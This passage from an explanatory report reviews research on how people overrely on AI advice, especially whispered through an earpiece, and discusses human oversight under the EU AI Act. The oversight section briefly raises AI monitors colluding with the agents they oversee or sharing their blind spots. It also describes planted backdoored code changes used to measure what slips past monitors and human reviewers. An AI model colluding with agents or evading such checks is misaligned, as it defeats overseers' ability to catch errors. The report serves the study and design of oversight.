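People also found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for immediate advice. The more people liked and trusted a design, the worse they tended to do when its advice was wrong, so a developer who chooses the design users prefer could choose a worse one.

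The three kinds of forcing didn't differ significantly in their effects, but some would be much more practical than others with an earpiece. A 30-second wait is useless to a paramedic with a doctor on the radio, and asking the assistant for advice aloud takes time and interrupts the conversation. Making her own decision before hearing the advice is more practical. This seemed to limit overreliance among Swaroop's participants under time pressure, although Haduong and Smith's experiment showed that answering first doesn't always protect people from it.

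In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants read descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and then heard an AI's recommendation, with no text on the screen. They changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them. When it agreed, they almost never changed their diagnosis, and their confidence rose.

The researchers, who were not medical professionals, didn't score the diagnoses for correctness, so we can't tell how many of these changes were mistakes. But people who have just committed to an answer evidently give it up quite often when a voice contradicts them, even with no deadline.

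### Pointing to a problem without giving the answer

An assistant can also tell people that a decision matters without telling them what to decide. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues compared the two approaches in chess (*Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?*, INSEAD Knowledge). About 300 players from 55 countries, 36 of them with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments (an "action signal"). In others, it only flagged such moments as important (an "attention signal"). Players also played some games without help.

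Action signals and attention signals were both better than no help. Action signals improved the flagged moves most, but players made more mistakes and took longer to decide in the moves that followed. One player admitted to getting lazy and trusting the signals "without calculating". Attention signals improved the flagged moves less, but players also did better in the moves that followed.

The AI's advice was highly accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether players would catch its errors. But it suggests that people who receive an answer do less of the thinking they would need to catch an error. After hearing several correct statements about a patient, a paramedic might understand the case less well when the assistant makes its first mistake.

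An attention signal directs people to something without giving an answer, so it can't give them a wrong one. It can still flag something unimportant or miss something important, and people may learn to ignore it if it is usually wrong. In the Copenhagen trial, about four in five alerts were false, and alerts made little difference to what dispatchers did.

For attention signals to help, the person also has to be able to work out the answer. Attention signals alone gave expert chess players more than 70% of the benefit of action signals, but weaker players got less. Chess players can see the whole board, whereas a paramedic told to check for blood thinners may have to ask the patient's daughter. If the doctor needs an answer in two seconds, the paramedic has no time to ask. The researchers suggest using action signals when speed matters most and the advice is reliable, such as when pilots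 must avoid a collision.

### Explanations, sources and the chance to check

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations made people accept more wrong answers from an AI as well as more right ones, even though an explanation might help people spot flaws in the reasoning. With the AI's help, each of the 308 participants answered eight hard two-choice questions from a set of 12, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The study varied whether the AI's answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

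| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without any support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible. With sources, people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but they were still poor at telling the two apart.

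In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on how people detect AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that the difference arises because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

But checking takes time. Kim and colleagues found that when an answer was wrong, people spent an average of 1.39 minutes on the question if the answer came with sources alone, and 0.89 minutes if it came with nothing. They opened a source for only about a quarter of the answers that had one. A paramedic getting advice through an earpiece has no link to open, and can't take an extra half minute to follow one.

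Some of the wrong explanations also contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction. However, only three explanations contained one, and the researchers hadn't planted them, so other features of those questions could have reduced reliance. Contradictions may also be harder to notice by ear, as in Utz's appendicitis example.

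Showing people the separate verdicts behind the AI's overall advice didn't help them catch its errors. The 240 participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged whether used cars were overpriced. Some saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. People who saw the separate verdicts followed correct advice more often (74.7% compared with 69.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.8% compared with 41.9%).

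People took agreement between the two verdicts as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them did not affect people's decisions. An assistant that whispers "pills and history agree" could persuade people in the same way, even if it drew both conclusions from the same misheard sentence.

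People may not use other sources even when they have easy access to them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time. A button next to the chatbot opened a web search, and participants could also consult any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Checking depended much more on the person than on the question. Eighty-two people visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 didn't do so for any. People who trusted chatbots more checked less. Visiting more of these websites didn't predict higher accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions on which search results were misleading. If earpiece wearers differ in how much they check in the same way, making checks easier would mostly help those who already tend to check.

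### Choosing when to advise

An assistant could adapt its advice to the person and the decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos have since built a system that does this, according to Harvard's engineering school. It chooses among several kinds of help, including a full recommendation, a partial explanation and no answer. The choice depends on the person's estimated skill, how much they enjoy effortful thinking and how confident the AI is. The system learned which choices work best through reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trying actions and receiving feedback on the results.

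In two online experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people chose exercise programmes for fictional patients. Those who used a version of the system designed to maximise accuracy made significantly better decisions than those who always got a recommendation and an explanation. In many cases they also did better than either the AI or people working alone. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a similar method with four types of assistance and reports that improving people's learning was harder than improving their immediate accuracy.

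A simple calculation shows why it makes sense to adapt to the person's skill. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the person would get it right with probability s, and the AI is right with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated and that the person switches to the AI's answer in a fraction f of disagreements, whoever is right. The AI corrects the person with probability f × q × (1 − s) and misleads them with probability f × (1 − q) × s. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

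change in accuracy = f × (q − s)

If people can't tell good advice from bad, giving them an answer helps only when the AI is more likely to be right than they are. If an AI is right 90% of the time and people switch to its answer in half of disagreements, its advice would raise the accuracy of someone who is right 70% of the time by 10 percentage points, but lower that of someone who is right 95% of the time by 2.5 points. An assistant could therefore give a trainee the answer and give an experienced paramedic only an attention signal, or nothing.

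Withholding doubtful advice can improve people's decisions because they hear fewer errors, even if they get no better at catching them. The drawback is that silence could mean either that the assistant detected no problem or that its advice was too uncertain to give.

### Spoken doubt and tone of voice

An unsure assistant could express its doubt in words. The closest test of spoken doubt used weather forecasts. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (Stokes, Sanker and colleagues, 2024), 218 people decided whether to salt roads that might freeze. Salting cost $1,000 of a fictional budget, and not salting cost $3,000 if the road froze, so salting made sense if the chance of freezing was at least one in three.

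Some people saw only a graph of the forecast. Others saw the graph without its scale and either read or heard a description with words such as "might" and "could potentially". The synthetic voices spoke these words at 65% of normal speed and at a slightly lower pitch, to sound uncertain.

People who heard the forecast made riskier decisions than those who read it, and the readers were less confident. Listeners didn't trust the forecasts more, and which of the six American voices they heard made little difference. The hedged wording seems to have made readers cautious but not listeners, which is a poor sign for expressing doubt aloud. However, nobody had to reject a wrong recommendation, and each description ran to about 50 words. Listeners might notice a single "maybe" more easily if it came before only two words of whispered advice.

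Stating an AI's confidence as a number may be no clearer than stating it in words. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), some people took an AI's "confidence" to mean the chance that its answer was right. Others took it to mean the proportion of the answer that was right, and one person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer. A wearer who shared that last view would hear "ninety percent sure" as a reason not to check.

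Warren and colleagues then tested labels showing a chatbot's confidence or sources on 5,151 people. The labels slightly changed how people judged the chatbot's answer, but the effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. The experiment measured opinions of the answers rather than decisions. When the Swedish ambulance dispatchers mentioned earlier made decisions, they followed an AI's choices about equally often whether its confidence was high or low.

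An assistant might also convey doubt through its tone. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues compared a human-like voice, with audible breaths and hesitations such as "ähm", to a deliberately flat, mechanical one. People noticed a marked difference, but it didn't significantly affect how often they changed their diagnosis. The hesitations may have signalled doubt while the human-like voice's warmth made the advice more credible, and the two effects could have cancelled out. Because the voices differed in several ways, the experiment can't rule this out.

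Warmth did matter in text. Yazan and colleagues gave half of their participants a chatbot that used emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!" These participants had about twice the odds of accepting a wrong answer as those who used the neutral chatbot (p = 0.030). A plain style has no drawback in an earpiece and takes fewer words, so it seems the safer choice, although the results for spoken voices don't directly support it.

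### What could work through an earpiece

No experiment with private spoken advice and a deadline directly supports the following suggestions. They are inferences from the studies above and from how little a person can take in while someone is waiting. The table shows different ways an assistant might word the same whisper. The times assume 200 words a minute and are rough, since long words take longer to say.

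| What the whisper does | Example | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Gives an answer | "On anticoagulants" | 0.6 s |
| Directs attention | "Check blood thinners" | 0.9 s |
| Expresses doubt | "Possibly on anticoagulants" | 0.9 s |
| Names the source | "Anticoagulants, according to daughter" | 1.2 s |

The differences in length between these ways of giving advice are negligible, so time is no reason to prefer an answer alone. Prompting people to check the advice has the best support, from the chess experiment, and it suits a paramedic who has the evidence within reach. Having the assistant express doubt aloud has the weakest support. It would also help only if the assistant's confidence tended to be lower when it was wrong, and its confidence may be high even when it has misheard a drug name.

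Naming the source of a claim could help more in spoken advice than on a screen, because the wearer may have heard what the source said. For example, a paramedic who remembers a patient's daughter mentioning only diabetes tablets can reject the assistant's claim that she mentioned another drug, without looking anything up. But the assistant could name the wrong person as the source of a mistaken claim, which might make the claim more convincing.

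The assistant could also give the wearer time to form her own answer before it advises her. It might wait until she has answered the doctor and speak only if it disagrees. She would then have her own judgment to compare with the advice, but she would have to correct herself aloud, which she may be reluctant to do. Or the assistant could give the cue to check as soon as the doctor starts the question, then hold back its own answer for a second or two. That would only suit questions the assistant can predict.

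Warnings given before a shift may help people catch an AI's errors. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings that an AI can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects, while descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising. A paramedic who knows that her assistant confuses diabetes drugs with blood thinners would know which advice to doubt, and the warning would take no time during the call.

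A transcript could let the wearer check the exact words of spoken advice after hearing them. No known experiment has tested whether adding a transcript to spoken advice helps people catch its errors. Reading it during the call would take her eyes off the patient, which removes the main advantage of an earpiece. It would be more useful a few minutes later, when she hands the patient over and can still correct what she told the doctor.

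A lasting record would also allow feedback like that in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but with a longer delay. The ambulance service could compare the assistant's statements with the hospital's findings and tell paramedics which of its errors they had passed on and which good advice they had rejected. Research on accountability suggests that paramedics should know about the review in advance. The record would need to include what they said and did as well as what they heard, because the advice alone can't show which parts they followed.

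## What do these findings mean for people who oversee AI systems?

An overseer is a person whose job is to check an AI system's output and who can reject it or stop the system. If all mistakes matter equally, checking helps only when she corrects wrong outputs more often than she rejects right ones. This becomes harder as the AI becomes more accurate. Hurried advice through an earpiece could cancel the benefit of checking if it makes her even slightly worse at catching errors. No known experiment has tested overseers who receive private spoken advice, so organisations that want to use it have to reason from separate findings.

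### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets four conditions for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant information, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. In more practical terms, the research on advice suggests that overseers need evidence that doesn't come from the AI, enough time, the skill to judge the advice, the authority to refuse it, and feedback.

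Suppose an engineer approves or rejects the actions an AI agent wants to take on a hospital's computer network. An assistant in her ear describes each action in a few words, such as "routine update". To check the description, she has to read the commands the agent wants to run. Listening leaves her eyes free to read them, but also makes it easy to approve the action without reading anything.

The engineer's evidence also has to be independent of the AI. Gaube and colleagues give the example of air traffic controllers who compare an AI system's output with flight strips and alerts from ground staff. A second AI is a weaker check. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) warns that AI monitors may share blind spots with the agents they oversee, or collude with them. So the engineer shouldn't treat the assistant's description as independent support for the agent's proposed action.

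People who oversee AI systems are often short of time even when nobody is waiting for them to answer by radio. The policy researcher Ben Green told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2025). But the engineer can usually delay an update for a minute, which is longer than a paramedic can delay answering a doctor's question.

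Hearing AI advice through an earpiece doesn't give people the skill to judge a command or a drug, and it may make that skill harder to use when the advice contains numbers or comparisons, which listeners seem to handle worse than readers.

Because the assistant's advice is private, the engineer can ignore it without anyone noticing. But privacy can also make it harder for her to reject the agent's action. Her refusal is visible and may hold up her colleagues, and if the assistant warned her against the action, nobody else knows she had that reason to refuse.

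Feedback is where private speech does worst. Without a recording, nobody can tell her later which of the assistant's errors she missed.

### When checking reduces errors

Let e be the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, h the share of wrong outputs that the overseer corrects, and f the share of right outputs that she wrongly rejects. The share of final decisions that are wrong is:

final error = e × (1 − h) + (1 − e) × f

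The first part is the errors she fails to correct, and the second is the right outputs she rejects. If she approved everything, the final error would simply be e. Checking therefore beats blind approval only under the condition given earlier, with both kinds of mistake now counted as equally harmful:

e × h > (1 − e) × f

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the overseer rejects 2% of its right outputs.

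| | h | Errors left uncorrected | Right outputs rejected | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Checks carefully | 0.59 | 2.05% | 1.9% | 3.95% |
| Checks less well | 0.41 | 2.95% | 1.9% | 4.85% |

Careful checking removes 1.05 percentage points of error when h is 0.59, 0.15 points when h is 0.41, and none when h is 0.38.

The two values of h come from the alien medicine experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, in which people followed 41% of the AI's wrong or second-best recommendations without a timer and 59% with one. That AI failed to recommend the best medicine 40% of the time, so people had much more reason to doubt it than an overseer would have to doubt an AI that is wrong 5% of the time.

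Rejecting an error also doesn't guarantee the right answer, since the players had five medicines to choose from. If only 80% of rejected errors led to the right answer, h would be 0.47 with careful checking and 0.33 with weaker checking. The final error rate would then be 4.5% with careful checking and 5.3% with weaker checking, and the latter is worse than approving everything.

The example can't predict how any real overseer would perform, because f is an invented number and time pressure might change it too. It only shows that a fairly small loss in checking can remove most of the benefit of checking.

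### Why a more accurate AI is harder to check

As the AI improves, an overseer has fewer errors to correct and more right outputs to reject by mistake. The table shows the highest share of right outputs she can reject before checking does more harm than good, assuming she corrects 59% of the errors however accurate the AI is.

| AI's error rate | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Highest f at which checking still helps |
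|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 14.8% |
| 5% | 50 | 3.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 0.6% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0.06% |

She may not keep correcting 59%, however. Someone who checks 50 outputs a day from the most accurate of these systems would see an error about once every 20 working days, which gives her little practice and little reason to stay alert. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight overall, mainly because they overrated their own judgment. An overseer could therefore check too little and also trust herself too much when she disagrees with the AI.

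The overseer may also no longer be the better judge. Suppose the AI answers 95% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the overseer, working alone, answers 80% correctly. If their errors are unrelated, they disagree on 23% of the questions, and the AI is right in 83% of those disagreements. To improve on the AI's answers, the overseer would have to recognise the other 17%, where she is right.

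One reply is that rare errors can be the most serious. Suppose the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs, and the overseer corrects 41% of its errors and rejects 2% of its right outputs. In 10,000 outputs, she corrects about four errors and rejects about 200 right outputs. Her oversight is worthwhile if a missed error does more than about 49 times as much harm as a needless rejection. This could easily be true for the engineer, since a missed error might let an agent delete patient records, while a needless rejection might delay an update by a few minutes.

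Being able to reject an AI's output also has value that average accuracy doesn't measure. The formula treats every output separately, but an overseer who notices several strange actions in a row can stop the whole system. People may also want a human to keep control over certain decisions, even if that human makes more mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, suggest that the EU's rules may reflect such a choice. They add that rejecting too much output also has drawbacks, including for the people whose rights depend on the decision.

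### When an AI gives its reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, shows that people can get worse at checking an AI's advice when it comes with reasons. In the experiment, 228 people screened 48 proposals for new projects and made 3,002 decisions in total. Some reviewers worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

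The proposals were real entries in a 2024 competition on health equity. The Harvard Business School AI Institute says 72 of the reviewers were experts and 156 were not, although some press accounts describe them all as experienced.

Reviewers with the AI's help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with its recommendations, according to the working paper by Lane and Boussioux (2025). The effect was strongest when the AI recommended rejection. Okoone, a technology consultancy, reports in its summary of the 2026 version that reviewers agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with either kind of help and 54% of the time without it. Since reviewers who didn't see the AI's verdict still reached it more than half the time, a high rate of agreement is not in itself a sign of blind trust.

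The 2026 version also compared reviewers' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes the study's main result, which is that the AI's recommendations improved decisions only when given without reasons, even though reviewers complied more when they saw reasons. Reviewers who saw reasons were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, including wrong ones, so they turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced. The researchers conclude that the reasons were "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

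The experts' verdict is an imperfect standard because nobody can be sure which early proposals will succeed. The working paper also describes rapid screening as mentally demanding, but the three conditions varied the AI's help rather than the workload, so the experiment can't show that being busy made reviewers defer to the AI.

The reviewers read the AI's advice, so the experiment doesn't test speech. A three-word whisper is too short to include a persuasive argument or evidence. The lack of argument could be an advantage for an earpiece, but without evidence the engineer would still have to read the commands.

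### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 turns some of an overseer's needs into legal requirements for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the text that the European Commission publishes, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
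- remain aware of automation bias, in particular when the system gives information or recommendations for people's decisions
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum. Separate confirmation is important because, in Skitka's flight experiments, two people who watched the same instruments together caught no more errors than one.

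Article 14 does not specify whether advice should arrive by voice or on a screen, how much time a person should get to check it, or whether anyone else should be able to hear it. A spoken assistant could meet or fail the requirements, depending on how people use it.

Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the article requires awareness of automation bias, not prevention, so a provider might just add a warning to the instructions. Skitka's experiments give reason to doubt that this would be enough, since the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't significantly reduce errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because the article requires effective oversight, providers should have to take measures to make automation bias less likely.

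The law also divides responsibility in a way that doesn't match the causes of the problem. The provider designs the system, but the organisation that uses it, called the deployer, controls the workload and working environment. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. Even if a provider built a good earpiece assistant, an ambulance service could still give paramedics too little time to question it.

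None of these oversight requirements apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as education, asylum and criminal justice, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

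The same regulation narrows the definition of a safety component, which is one of the grounds for classifying an AI system as high-risk. The definition excludes systems that only assist users or offer convenience. A driving assistant that its maker presents purely as user assistance might therefore avoid being classified as high-risk on this ground, even if drivers rely on it in dangerous moments.

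Technical standards could make the requirements more specific, because the Act presumes that systems meeting those standards comply with the law. But by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

### Can people do what the rules assume?

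In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight they require. As a result, Green argues, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, and give agencies and vendors a way to avoid responsibility.

Governments often adopt an algorithm because they expect it to be more accurate than their staff, but then rely on the same staff to correct it. Green's criticism is therefore strongest when the overseer has no evidence beyond what the algorithm uses.

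Green also discusses evidence that people can sometimes catch an algorithm's errors. Staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode an algorithm's risk scores more often when a technical fault had made the scores wrong. They could compare each score with what the caller said and with other information about the family, so they had some of the independent evidence that an overseer needs. Asking people for their own judgment before they see the AI's can also reduce overreliance, but earlier experiments show that some overreliance remains.

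These results suggest that good working conditions can make oversight more effective, and Green's own proposal allows for this. Agencies would first have to justify using an algorithm and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan before the algorithm is used. Under such a rule, an ambulance service would first have to test whether its paramedics can ignore bad advice from the earpiece, instead of assuming they can.

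Policymakers continue to rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as quickly becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have human oversight requirements that are similar to the EU's but less specific.

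### Choosing between a voice, a screen and a pause

Voice seems most suitable when the message is short, the overseer can see independent evidence, and someone can undo a mistake. A prompt such as "check the left arm" meets these conditions. Voice also suits a few narrow tasks where obeying without checking is justified, such as avoiding a mid-air collision.

A screen is safer than a voice for doses, prices, comparisons and anything else the overseer has to read to judge. The engineer could hear "new action waiting" and then look at the commands, so the voice would alert her without recommending a decision. If she never needs to look away from the screen, there is little reason to add a voice.

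Organisations could require overseers to pause before actions that are hard to undo, or when the assistant contradicts them. A pause only helps if overseers have something to check during it, and it works better if they record their own judgment before hearing the assistant's. Where a pause is impossible and a mistake could be serious, the assistant should probably direct their attention instead of giving an answer.

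They could also ask people to check fewer decisions. Agarwal and colleagues study which cases an AI should decide alone and which it should help a person decide. An overseer who handles 20 doubtful cases a day has more time for each than one who has to approve 500, most of them routine. But this division depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts its errors, and nobody would check the cases it decides alone.

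### What to record

A useful record would show what the assistant said, when it stopped speaking, what the overseer decided and when, and whether the decision turned out to be right. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could check the timing of decisions for signs of inattention. If the engineer approves a long list of commands half a second after hearing "routine update", she probably hasn't read them, but a quick approval of a familiar command might be reasonable.

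One decision is rarely enough to show automation bias, because anyone can miss an error. An organisation would need to examine many decisions by the same overseer or on the same kind of task. It would also need a way to establish the right answer to each, which is easier for a decision about a blood thinner than for the fairness of a hiring decision.

### Auditing overseers with planted errors

A checklist can show that a system has a stop button, but not whether anyone would press it in time. An organisation can test this by planting errors and counting how many of them people catch. The US Transportation Security Administration does this by projecting images of weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray scans. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* proposes a similar test for AI companies, which would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measure the share that gets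 past both AI monitors and human reviewers.

Testing the whole process is important because overseers can't catch errors in activity they never see. According to the same paper, less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. But an organisation also needs separate results for the human reviewers, because good AI monitors could make the overall results look strong even if the reviewers catch very little.

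The audit should also count how often overseers reject correct outputs. With both rates and an estimate of how often the AI is wrong, an organisation can use the formula to tell whether its checking helps.

An organisation would need many planted errors to get a clear answer. If an overseer catches 12 out of 20, her true catch rate could plausibly be from 36% to 81%. To distinguish reliably between catch rates of 59% and 41%, the organisation would need about 120 planted errors with voice and 120 with a screen. It could spread them across many overseers, but would need somewhat more if each person judged several.

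Planting errors also changes how often overseers encounter them. If the AI is wrong once in 1,000 outputs and auditors plant an error in one of every 50, overseers encounter errors about 20 times as often as they otherwise would. That may keep them more alert, in which case the results would overstate how well they do without the audit. The planted errors also need to resemble the AI's real ones, since people who catch absurd mistakes may still miss plausible ones.

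Auditors who test people by planting errors must be able to prevent any harm those errors could cause. A company can plant a backdoor in a code change and automatically block the change if the reviewer approves it. An ambulance service can't safely give paramedics false advice about a real patient, so it would have to test them in simulations, with a deadline and someone talking to them while they listen to the AI.
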